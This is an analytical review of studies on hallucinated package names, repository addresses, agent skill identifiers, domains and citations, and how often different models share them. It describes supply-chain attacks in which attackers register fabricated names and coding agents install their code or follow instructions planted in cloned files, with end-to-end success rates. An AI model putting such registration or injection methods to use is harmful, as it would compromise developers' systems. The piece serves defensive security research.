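Churilov compared each pair of models using Jaccard similarity, the share of their combined false names that both models produced. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini produced 1,005 distinct false names between them, including 344 that both produced, so their similarity is 344 / 1,005, or 0.342, the highest of the ten pairs. The average was 0.219, and the lowest was 0.173, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's two models scored 0.176, below the average, so coming from the same company did not make their lists more similar.

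Jaccard similarity makes the sharing look smaller than most readers would expect. If two lists each contain n names and have s in common, together they contain 2n − s distinct names, so J = s / (2n − s). The share of each list that is also on the other is then

s / n = 2J / (1 + J)

A similarity of 0.219 means that two equally long lists share about 36 percent of their names. The least similar pair shares 29 percent, while DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini share 51 percent. A developer who switched from one of those two models to the other would still be exposed to about half of the same false names.

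All five models produced 104 of the same false names, called universal names, of which 88 were Python names and 16 were JavaScript names. Another 128 names came from exactly four of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 605 distinct false names. If each of the other four models had independently produced 36 percent of those, only about ten would have appeared on all five lists, rather than 104. The overlaps between different pairs of models must therefore contain many of the same names.

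Of the 104 universal names, 54 are one edit (a character added, removed or changed) away from the name of a registered package. Some of these matches could be coincidences, because PyPI now holds about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Churilov dropped an earlier limit of two edits because it matched 81 of the 104 names, too many for the match to be informative. Four of the JavaScript names belong to a namespace that an organisation owns, so no outsider could register them.

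"Universal" here means that every model in the study invented the name. Adding a sixth model could only shorten the list or leave it unchanged. The 215 names that Lanyado found across four models in 2024 therefore do not show that models agreed more then than they do now, particularly since he also asked different questions and covered more languages.

### Rare names and frequent ones

Only 104 of the 2,282 distinct false names in the study are universal, but they make up a large share of the false names the models wrote, counting repeats. The percentages and averages in this table are calculated from Churilov's totals.

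| Produced by | Distinct names | Fabricated mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 104 (4.6%) | 2,699 (42%) | 26 |
| One to four models | 2,178 (95.4%) | 3,664 (58%) | 1.7 |

Universal names make up about 1 in 22 of the distinct fabricated names, but 42 percent of the fabricated mentions in the answers.

When each distinct name is counted once, the 2026 models overlap nearly as little as those of 2024. Churilov does not say how many names came from exactly one model, but his other figures allow a rough estimate. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini each produced a distinct name about 1.7 times on average. If Sonnet and Gemini repeated themselves equally often, the five models' lists of distinct names contain about 3,730 entries in total. The 232 names from four or five models account for 1,032 of those entries, which leaves about 2,700 for the other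 2,050 names. Each of these came from one, two or three models, so between 1,400 and 1,725 must have come from only one, or 61 to 76 percent of all distinct names. That is not far below the 81 percent of 2024, even though universal names make up 42 percent of the mentions in the same data.

Some link between frequency and sharing is expected, because a name needs at least five mentions to be universal, one from each model, and a name that suits many prompts has many chances to reach every list. But the 104 universal names needed only 520 mentions to meet that minimum, and they had 2,699, or about 26 each. Churilov does not break the mentions down by model, so they may be unevenly divided. One model could have produced a name 22 times and each of the others only once.

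Universal names are still uncommon. At most 1.4 percent of the answers contained one, and the average universal name appeared once in about 7,700 answers. But the prompts covered a wide range of programming topics, so a developer whose task tends to produce a particular name would see it much more often.

### What one answer per prompt hides

Because each model answered each prompt only once, chance alone could keep a name off one model's list. For example, if two identical models can invent the same 100 false names, and each model gives each name half the time, then in one run both will give about 25 of the names and only one will give another 50. Their Jaccard similarity will be only about 25 / 75, or 0.33.

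In general, if each model independently gives a name with probability p, both give it with probability p², and at least one does with probability 2p − p². With many such names, the similarity is about p / (2 − p).

| Chance that each model gives a name | Both give it | At least one gives it | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 0.33 |
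| 20% | 4% | 36% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1% | 19% | 0.05 |

An average of 0.219 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a model would score against itself on a second run of the same prompts. If Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.9 against itself, its score of 0.176 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would mean that the two models mostly make different errors, which is how Churilov reads it. If it scored 0.25, most of the apparent difference would be sampling noise. Churilov did not make this comparison, though it would have cost little. He estimates that the whole study cost about $1,160 in model fees, and DeepSeek's 39,969 answers cost $11.11.

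The repetition test by Spracklen and colleagues allows a very rough estimate of how much two runs of the same model would overlap. False names came back in 46 to 57 percent of reruns on average, and putting those values into p / (2 − p) gives a similarity of 0.30 to 0.40. By this estimate, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini overlap about as much as two runs of one model would. But the newer models may repeat themselves more or less than the older ones did. The true figure is also likely to be higher than this estimate, because a name missing from one answer can still reach the list through the answer to another prompt.

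Chance affects the universal list even more, because a name must appear on all five models' lists. If a name has an 80 percent chance of reaching each list in one run, it will reach all five only 33 percent of the time. The number of names that all five models can produce is therefore probably well above 104.

Collecting more answers would find more of these names but would not necessarily raise the Jaccard similarity. Suppose two models share 100 false names that each gives half the time, and each model also has 1,000 names of its own that it gives 5 percent of the time. One run yields 25 names in common out of 175, a similarity of 0.14. After ten runs, nearly all of the shared names are on both lists, but each list also has about 400 names that the other model never produces, and the similarity falls to 0.11. Jaccard figures from studies with different numbers of prompts or repetitions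 are therefore not directly comparable.

A more stable measure would be the chance that, when one model invents a package name, another model given the same prompt produces the same name. This chance does not shift as the number of runs grows, and it can be compared directly with how often a model repeats itself. Researchers could calculate it from Churilov's stored answers.

### Real names that count as false ones

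The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 universal names and fabrication rates of 4.62 to 6.10 percent. The fourth version, from November 2026, replaced all of these figures, but the old ones still appear elsewhere, for example in a conference abstract from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026).

Two mistakes account for most of the change. The earlier versions checked the models' output against old lists of packages, so they counted some packages registered after the lists were made as fabricated. They also treated the name in an import statement as the package name, so a correct program could appear to contain a fabrication. Python code imports the image library Pillow under the name PIL, for example. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions counted as fabricated, including 189 that were import names of real packages. The rates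 fell by about a fifth for every model.

The universal list shrank by more than the headline figures suggest. Churilov could not reproduce the reported count of 127 names, because his stored data gave 139 under the old method. He removed 35 names, 26 of which were import names of real packages.

Those 26 are nearly half of the 54 such names in the whole study, whereas only 5 percent of the truly false Python names were universal. The difference makes sense, because every competent model will write a correct import. A checking method that mistakes real names for false ones will therefore exaggerate how often models share their fabrications, especially among the names that every model produces.

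Djire and colleagues found a related error in how earlier studies checked Python names. Modules that come with Python, such as json, are not on PyPI, so a simple comparison with the registry marks them as fabricated. For the small models they tested, this error raised the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7 to 32.3 percent at a temperature of 1. The error affected none of the names in Churilov's study. Even if the 2024 study made it, it could hardly have changed the 81 percent figure, because Python's standard library has only a few hundred modules and the study found 76,489 distinct names.

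Zheng and colleagues compared six models on Rust coding tasks: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and the largest available versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and OpenCoder. The tasks came from 1,001 Stack Overflow questions, 793 documented functions in open-source projects and 1,000 descriptions of popular crates (Rust packages). The resulting programs referred to crates 48,494 times, and 22.23 percent of those references did not match any known crate. The rate ranged from 16.18 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90 percent for Claude 4 Opus.

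Because many of the unmatched names were real Rust modules, Zheng's team compared these across models separately from the rest.

| Type of name | Mean Jaccard similarity | Highest pair | Produced by two or more models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real modules mistaken for crates | 0.44 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Other unmatched names | 0.16 | 0.21 | 25% |

The models agreed most on names that were not invented. Pooling these with the invented names would have overstated how much the models agreed on fabrications. The relevant figure for slopsquatting is the 0.16 for invented names, slightly below the lowest pair of models in Churilov's study. About as many invented names came from only one model each (75 percent) as in 2024 (81 percent).

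Even the 0.16 may be too high, because several of the most frequent names look like extraction errors. The same error applied to the same common piece of Rust code would create the same false name for every model. On the other hand, random variation between the models' answers lowers the figure, as it does in Python. The overlap in names that developers would try to install could also be different, because a reference in Rust code does not download a crate unless the crate is listed in the project's configuration file.

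### Related models and planted names

Raj and Sahu report much more agreement within a model family than the 2024 study did. When their coding assistant could not get an acceptable answer from Llama 3.1 8B, it passed the prompt to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model also failed on 71 of 85 such prompts (84 percent). On adversarial prompts, the two models often produced the same false names.

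This is weak evidence that related models make similar mistakes. The 84 percent is the share of prompts on which both models gave a suspect name, even if the names differed, and about half of the suspect names across the experiment belonged to registered packages. The larger model was also tested only on prompts where the smaller one had already failed. Without knowing how often the larger model fails on other prompts, or how a model from another company would do on the same 85, it is impossible to tell how much of the agreement comes from the models being related and how much from the prompts being difficult. Raj and Sahu say they could not afford to run the comparison with another family.

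*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested whether 17 models would go along with requests that already contained something false, such as the name of a package that does not exist. The models went along with 94 percent of the prompts about false npm packages, 87 percent of those about false Rust crates and 63 percent of those about false Python modules. For the largest models, the figures were 87, 84 and 50 percent. Some plausible-looking names were accepted by nearly every model.

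When two models accept the same false claim, their false agreement doesn't show that they independently invented the same name, because the person asking supplied it. Acceptance rates this high would also produce false agreement between models that aren't especially similar. If two models each accept 94 percent of the false npm packages and their errors are unrelated, both will accept about 88 percent of them. These results are therefore not evidence that separate models come up with the same names unprompted.

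### How far the 2026 figures reach

Refusals probably lower the measured overlap between models, because a model that gives no code for a prompt cannot produce the false package name that other models give for it. GPT-5.4-mini gave no code for 31.5 percent of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 18.8 percent. The size of the effect is unclear because many of those prompts may not have needed a package. Refusals cannot explain the high overlap in the most similar pair, since that pair includes GPT-5.4-mini, which refused the most.

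The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Churilov expects that this would lower the fabrication rates, but he did not test the models on new prompts. It could also raise or lower the overlap between models, depending on which false names disappeared.

Five models from four companies are also a small sample, and none is newer than spring 2026. GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller model and ran with minimal reasoning to save money, and DeepSeek may have switched versions during the tests. Churilov tested neither small open models nor agents that can search a registry before they recommend a package. Djire and colleagues still found average fabrication rates of 16 to 48 percent in small open models, in work they presented in October 2026, but they set out to measure rates and defences, not whether the models invented the same names.

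## Fabricated repositories, agent skills and web addresses

People can install a package using only its name, but the address of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub includes both the owner's account name and the project's name. The list awesome-python, for example, is at vinta/awesome-python. People tend to remember the project and forget the owner, so they ask an AI coding assistant to clone (download) awesome-python and leave it to supply the owner's name.

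If the model behind the assistant has not learned a repository's owner and the assistant does not look it up, the model usually supplies a plausible one. This can happen even with well-known projects, because any number of GitHub accounts can hold a project with the same name. If the false owner's account doesn't exist, the download fails until somebody registers it. If the account exists and has a project of that name, the user gets the wrong code without an error message.

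An agent that runs the download command may also read the files it fetched and follow instructions in them as if they came from the user. Whoever controls the fabricated address could therefore influence both the agent and the software it builds.

### Six models and fifteen projects

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how often models give the wrong owner in a repository's address. They call registering these incorrect addresses "hallusquatting". They asked six models for a command to clone a named project, repeating each request 100 times per model. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub, and five controls dated from 2013 to 2018. The 9,000 queries went directly to the models, not through a coding assistant.

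| Model | Wrong owner, recent projects | Wrong owner, old projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |
| All six | 92.4% | 0.9% |

In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner in 100 attempts. The other seven pairings involved only three projects.

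Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since the only recent projects that a model got right were older than its official training cutoff. But the old projects were also more popular. Each had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, while most of the recent ones had between 8,000 and 51,000. An old project that few people use might do badly too. Obscurity alone has this effect on academic references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues on mental health, in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar disorders. The 0.9 percent figure therefore applies to a few of the most famous projects on GitHub, and nobody has measured the rate for the many old projects that are much less known.

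### Consistent within a model, rarely shared

For the old projects, each model gave an average of 1.4 different addresses in its 100 answers. For the recent ones the average was 29.7, but the number varied widely. In 26 of the 60 pairs, a single address made up more than half of the answers, and in 12 it made up at least 90 percent. One model, however, gave 91 different addresses for one project. The false package names in the ten-rerun test showed a similar split, with some almost always coming back and others almost never.

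Spira and colleagues overstate their result when they write that one registration would intercept most downloads in the concentrated pairs. According to their own tables, the dominant address was correct in 4 of the 26 pairs, and in 3 of the 12. In several others it pointed to a real account, such as Anthropic's or Microsoft's, that no outsider could register. The dominant address was both false and registrable in at least nine pairs, all from GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. Those nine account for about 745 of the 1,602 registrable addresses that the six models gave in their 6,000 answers about recent projects.

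A model may give the same false address every time while another model consistently gives a different one. For one project, GPT-5.2 gave one false address in all 100 of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave another in all 100 of its own.

Agreement was rare overall. The models produced 1,616 distinct addresses, and only 18 registrable ones came from two or more models. This overlap is not directly comparable with the overlap in package names, because many of the 1,616 addresses belonged to existing accounts.

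Some of the 18 were nevertheless among the most frequent answers. Averaging an address's share of answers over the six models gives the chance that someone who uses one of them, picked at random, will receive it. For five of the ten recent projects, the address with the highest average was registrable, and its average was between 23 and 35 percent. (For three of the other five, the highest-scoring address was the correct one.)

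An average can hide large differences between models. All six models produced one of these addresses, but of its 209 occurrences, 98 came from GPT-5.2 and 80 from GPT-5.1. The other four models gave it 31 times in 400 answers, or about 8 percent of the time. The two OpenAI models also supplied about 85 percent of the occurrences of a second address that all six produced.

The registrable addresses that led these rankings use the project's name as the owner's name too. Such addresses appeared in 40 of the 60 pairs. They made up almost half of the GPT models' answers, 15 to 38 percent of the Gemini models' and 10 to 16 percent of the Claude models'. A model can construct such an address from the request alone, so different models can easily give the same one.

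### What the coding assistant changes

Coding assistants can search the web before they download anything. Spira and colleagues repeated the requests in two assistants, Cursor CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and logged the resulting commands without executing them.

Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in only about 15 percent of 500 runs on the recent projects. It produced a usable address in 287 runs, and 235 of those addresses were wrong. The address was registrable in 26 percent of all runs, and Gemini CLI had not searched in any of those.

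Cursor CLI did much better with most models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and two newer Gemini models searched in 59 to 99 percent of runs, and their error rates fell to between 1.5 and 8 percent. GPT-5.2 had been one of the two main sources of predictable false addresses when the team queried it directly, so a search step can remove even a very persistent fabrication. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31 percent of runs. It made errors in every run without a search and in no others, for an average error rate of 71.5 percent.

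A further experiment in Cursor CLI covered five recent projects, three models and several ways of wording the request. It produced 1,381 usable addresses:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After a web search | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Without a web search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

This was not a controlled comparison, because the models chose when to search and might have skipped it on harder projects. But two of the three models had also answered the direct queries, where they never gave the right owner for four of these five projects. Most of the difference must therefore come from the search. The search failed mainly when projects shared a name. For one such project, each model got about half of its answers to a direct question wrong, because the search could not distinguish the project from its namesakes.

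How the user phrased the request strongly affected whether a model searched. The table shows results for one project, with 20 runs per cell.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clone X" | searched 94%, wrong 6% | searched 0%, wrong 100% | searched 94%, wrong 6% |
| "I need to clone X" | searched 79%, wrong 26% | searched 45%, wrong 65% | searched 100%, wrong 0% |
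| "What's the git clone command for X" | searched 100%, wrong 0% | searched 100%, wrong 0% | searched 100%, wrong 5% |
| "Print a shell command to clone X" | searched 10%, wrong 90% | searched 80%, wrong 20% | searched 0%, wrong 100% |

Simply telling the model to clone the project was safe with Gemini and GPT-5.2 but not with Sonnet. The opposite was true when the request was to print the command. No wording was safe with every model on every project. Sonnet's behavior also varied by project. It almost never searched when told to clone four of the five projects, but always did for the fifth. When asked to print a command, its search rate ranged from 5 to 80 percent.

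The team used the "print a shell command" wording for its direct queries to the models. In Cursor CLI, Gemini and GPT-5.2 usually answered this wording without searching, but they often searched when the request was worded differently. False addresses from direct queries therefore show what happens when these models skip the search.

An update to the assistant can change the outcome even if the model stays the same. With Gemini 3 Flash, a January 2026 version of Cursor CLI searched in 5 to 15 percent of runs and always produced the same registrable address for one project. The April version searched in 95 percent of runs when told to clone the project, and was wrong in 5.6 percent of those runs. But when asked to print the command, it was wrong 90 percent of the time.

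That project was separate from the ten recent ones. Models from different companies agreed on its false address more than on any other in the study. Both Gemini models and both GPT models gave it in 76 to 87 percent of answers to direct queries. The average over all six models was 57 percent, while the highest figure among the ten was 35 percent, so this project is an extreme case. In end-to-end tests using this project and one agent skill, the attack succeeded against all six coding assistants and all three personal assistants tested, in 20 to 100 percent of trials.

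### Agent skills

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Users can extend it with skills, which are folders of instructions and code. A public marketplace called ClawHub offers more than 56,000 of them. Each skill has a display name and a unique identifier used to install it. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

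Spira and colleagues ran three experiments on this step, with ten trials for each combination:

| What varied | Trials | Trials that led to an unregistered identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model (four models, one skill) | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| The skill (14 skills, one model) | 140 | 127 (91%) |
| The assistant (three assistants, three skills) | 90 | 85 (94%) |

In the first experiment, all 38 trials led to the same identifier. The four models were GPT-5.4 and three versions of Claude, so models from two companies agreed. None of the 40 trials led to the right skill.

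In some errors, the assistant dropped a generic word from the skill's name. In others, it joined the words of the display name with hyphens, although the publisher had registered the skill under a different identifier. The second kind of error is closer to a mechanical conversion than an invention, so models that hyphenate the same display name in the same way will get the same wrong identifier every time, even if they have nothing else in common.

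The assistants seem to drop the word because of a document they all share. ClawHub publishes a file of installation instructions that repeats the word throughout, and the assistant loads this file with every install request. The researchers suspect that models come to treat the word as boilerplate. They asked six chat models for an install command without the file, five times each, and none dropped the word in this way. So when different models make the same error, the cause may be in the prompt rather than in their training.

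The team chose the 14 skills because each had a name that an assistant was likely to shorten or an identifier that differed from its display name, so the percentages in the table do not describe ClawHub as a whole. For these experiments, the team also registered the missing identifiers and put harmless copies of the real skills behind them. It is unclear from the paper whether they did this before the trials. If they did, some assistants may have found the copies through ClawHub's search instead of making up the identifier.

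Searching was less reliable on ClawHub than on GitHub. Three of the 14 skills had documentation in Chinese, and when the team searched for their English display names, the real skill was not among the first ten results. A copy with an English description came first each time.

Most of the companies involved replied that the problem was not their responsibility. GitHub said that it intentionally lets people create repositories under available names, and that the risk comes from the models and the tools that rely on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor said the report fell outside their bug bounty programmes. ClawHub agreed that such identifiers are a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones.

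### Web domains

A model has more ways to get a web address wrong than to get a project's owner wrong, because it can invent any combination of words and any ending for the address. Anyone can register an unregistered domain for a small fee.

In July 2025, Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reported a small test in which the security company asked a model where to log in to 50 brands. SC Media identifies the model as GPT-4.1. Its answers contained 131 hostnames, and the brands did not control 34 percent of them. Of all the hostnames, 5 percent belonged to unrelated businesses and nearly 30 percent were unregistered, parked or inactive. An attacker could not have registered all of this second group, because parked domains already have owners.

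*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research lab of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is a far larger study. Unit 42 gave two small commercial models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5, and collected 2.1 million distinct web addresses. About 37 percent of them led nowhere. The share was 35 percent at temperature 0.1, 33 percent at 0.7 and 43 percent at 1.5. As with packages, these rates do not show whether the same names recurred.

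Most of the addresses that led nowhere were no use to an outsider, because they were made-up pages or subdomains on domains that somebody already owned. According to Unit 42, only 10.8 percent, or about 87,630 addresses, were on unregistered domains, yet its headline figure is about 250,000 unregistered domains. Each address contains only one registrable domain, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or count something else.

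Unit 42 defined one measure for domains that persist across temperatures and another for domains that both models produce, but it published only individual cases of recurrence, not an overall rate for either measure. One false domain, which resembled a postal service's online marketplace, appeared at all three temperatures, and both models produced addresses on it. Another appeared in five of the six combinations of model and temperature. Unit 42 chose these cases because criminals later registered the domains, so the cases don't show how common such recurrence is.

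The prompts also made fabrication more likely, because Unit 42 designed them to exploit models' tendency to accept whatever a question assumes. For example, Unit 42 asked for the administrative dashboard of the postal marketplace's campaigns, which invites an address whether or not such a dashboard exists. The wording of the prompts may therefore explain part of the agreement between the models.

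### Academic citations

An attacker can't register a fabricated citation and wait for visitors, as they could with a web domain. But more researchers have studied fabricated citations than fabricated domains, and some have checked whether the same fabrications recur.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them. Between 14 and 95 percent were fabricated, depending on the model. The researchers also repeated requests and scored how stable the references were. The highest average score for any model was 0.58 for real references and 0.23 for fabricated ones. The references that returned most often were famous papers that appear many times in training data.

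GPT-5.2 did the opposite with recent GitHub projects, where its false answers were often the most stable. The difference is probably due to how much the model has to make up. For a GitHub project, it only has to supply the owner, and the project's name is an obvious guess. A fabricated reference needs a title, several authors, a journal and a year. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found that models recombine real surnames from the field, attach well-known venues to papers that never appeared there and paraphrase the titles of real papers. Each step allows many variations, so a model is much less likely to repeat a whole reference exactly than a single account name.

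Fabricated references also seem to differ between models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether models reproduced fabricated references already circulating in the medical literature. The models rarely reproduced any part of them, and when they fabricated a reference, it was generally a different one. Errors were common enough for repeats to appear, since the share of answers with a fabricated reference ranged from 10 to 98 percent. But this is an indirect test of agreement between models, because the circulating references may have come from older models or from different questions.

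As with GitHub projects, errors are more common for recent work. Among the references that Xu and colleagues collected, 28 percent of those dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99 percent of those dated 2025.

A false reference can also recur because people copy it. Xu and colleagues checked the reference lists of 56,381 conference papers and found the same faulty citation of a real paper in 16 papers. Repetition alone therefore does not prove that a model keeps making the same thing up.

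### Dead links and unclaimed names in real documents

An address that leads nowhere may once have worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If a dead address has a copy in the archive, the study counts it as stale, and if not, as a likely invention. The archive does not hold every page, so some real pages that have since disappeared will count as inventions. (The study describes this error as running in the other direction.)

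This distinction matters for a discovery that was reported in the news in August 2026. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI agents a short summary of the site and links to its important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them.

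Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026). The domains hosted 8,265 llms.txt files or longer versions of them. On 120 sites, or about 2 percent, a file referred to a package or domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that would contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted it, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

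The outcome resembles slopsquatting, but the agents had copied the name from a company's own documentation rather than inventing it. Agents built on different models would all find the same name there, whatever their temperature or training, so their agreement is not evidence that models fabricate the same names.

The origin of the faulty names is less clear. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes the documentation as hallucinated, outdated or incorrect. In an interview that Schneier quotes, Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, pointed to packages and domains that their owners had abandoned. But if a company used a language model to write its file, the model could have fabricated a name, which the file then passed to agents that would never have produced it themselves. Registry and domain records could show whether a name had ever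 existed. Asking models the same question without the file would show whether they still produce the name, but the published accounts mention no such test.

A web search corrected most of the false GitHub addresses, but it would not reliably help here because it could lead an agent to the company's website, where the documentation contains the faulty name.

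## Why separate models arrive at the same fabrication

Agents that installed packages named in a faulty llms.txt file chose the same ones because they had read the same text. Churilov's five models had no such file to copy from, yet all of them produced the same 104 false names. This overlap can't be coincidence, because the models' lists averaged only about 750 names. If every model had drawn its names at random from a million equally likely ones, the expected number of names on all five lists would be less than one billionth.

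Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute to the same fabricated package name. The evidence is mostly indirect, because none of the studies traced such a name back through a model's training.

### Why models guess

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. A method due to Alan Turing estimates how common such gaps are from the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample, which roughly equals the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should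 get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, as it usually does at that stage.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does not stop models from guessing, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

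"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains why a model guesses, but not which guess it makes. In its mathematical analysis, every possible answer is equally likely to be right, so nothing favours one wrong answer over another. In the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, and models from three companies gave three different wrong titles for his dissertation.

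Two models that guess evenly among the 364 wrong dates would agree once in 364 times. More generally, if p_i and q_i are the probabilities that two models choose wrong answer i when both are wrong, the probability that they choose the same one is

Σ_i p_i q_i

Two models are likely to fabricate the same thing only if both favour the same answers. This is more likely with package names than with birthdays, because developers often name a package after what it does or what it works with. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a request for Python tools that handle weather-forecasting data. Llama 3.1 8B listed both real packages and plausible ones that don't exist. It had learned some valid names but did not reliably separate them from names that merely fitted the task.

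### Text that uses the wrong name

Churilov suggests that some false package names come from text that all the models share. Tutorials, forum posts and documentation often call a package by its module name or an informal name. AI companies collect much the same public text, so their models learn the same names and may put them in install commands, where only the registered name works.

The best support for this comes from Rust, where models agreed far more on the real modules they mistook for crates than on the other unmatched names. Module names appear throughout ordinary Rust code, so they occur many times in every model's training data, and the models are wrong only about what the names refer to. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models are applying patterns from Python, where importing a module looks much like importing a package.

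Four of the universal JavaScript names also fit this explanation. They begin with @ember/, a namespace that belongs to the web framework Ember. Developers import Ember's modules under names such as @ember/service, but nobody can install these modules separately because Ember ships them inside its main package. The module names appear in real Ember code, so a model could have copied them. Churilov argues instead that models extend the naming convention to install commands. These four names account for 148 of the 209 mentions of universal JavaScript names.

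The 54 universal names that are one edit away from a registered package account for 58 percent of all universal mentions. Some could be informal spellings that models learned from forum posts, but a model could also produce a near-match by following a naming rule. Churilov did not search any training text for the names.

A package name invented for one language can also be real in another. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7 percent of the fabricated Python names in their 2024 study were real JavaScript packages. Popular JavaScript packages appear in every large collection of code, so several models could carry the same name over into Python. However, npm, the JavaScript package registry, holds millions of names, and some invented Python names would match one of them by chance. We can't tell how much of the 8.7 percent reflects borrowing without checking how many equally plausible made-up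 names are also on npm.

Zheng and colleagues examined the false names in Rust that occurred more than ten times, excluding misplaced modules. They judged that 38.9 percent clearly came from other languages or from platforms such as Windows and Android. This figure has no chance baseline either. If this explanation is right, models should share borrowed names more often than other false names, but neither study reports whether they do.

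### Naming rules and default guesses

A model can also follow a rule to construct a name it has never seen. For recent GitHub projects, models often used the project's name as the owner's name, and assistants hyphenated the display names of agent skills. Two models that follow the same rule will produce the same string for the same request, even if their training had nothing else in common.

A rule makes models agree less when it leaves more details open. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the Go packages that small code models named in shell commands. The models had learned that Go packages are often on GitHub, but more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave were false. This rule determines the website but not the account or project, so two models could follow it and still give different addresses.

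Churilov attributes the 2026 models' higher fabrication rate in Python than in JavaScript to naming rules. Python packages follow a mixture of conventions, which gives a model more ways to combine the parts of a name. Even so, every model fabricated 88 of the 1,746 distinct false Python names (5.0 percent), compared with 16 of the 536 JavaScript names (3.0 percent), or 12 (2.2 percent) without Ember's. This suggests that the extra combinations did not scatter the models' guesses, but it is not decisive, because a higher fabrication rate also makes it more likely that every model will produce the same Python name.

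Zheng and colleagues also report that in 33 percent of the occurrences they analysed, the false name lacked a hyphen that the nearest real crate has. They think models tend to run the words in a name together, whereas Rust developers usually hyphenate them. But their published examples look like the names of ordinary Rust types in lower case, so their software may have wrongly counted some types as crates.

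Default patterns matter most when the right name is missing from the training text, as it probably was for many of the recent GitHub projects. This explains why several models fail on the same question, but they can still invent different names, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did for one project.

Studies of shared errors don't always distinguish between models that hallucinate on the same questions and models that give the same false answers. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that two Claude models overlapped by 61.6 percent and two DeepSeek models by 65.8 percent in the questions on which they hallucinated. These figures don't show whether the models gave the same false answers.

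### What post-training does to the range of answers

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give better answers. This post-training usually starts with example answers, continues with pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Post-training also makes a model's answers more like one another.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied how each training stage affects output diversity in Olmo 3, whose developers published its training data and the versions saved after each stage. They gave 15 kinds of task to three lines of the 7-billion-parameter model, sampled 16 answers per prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

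| Line | Example answers | Ranked pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think line was trained on worked solutions from only two other models, while the Instruct line used a broader set of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determines where diversity disappears. However, the two lines are not independent. Instruct's first stage started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 percent of its diversity, and recovered part of that loss.

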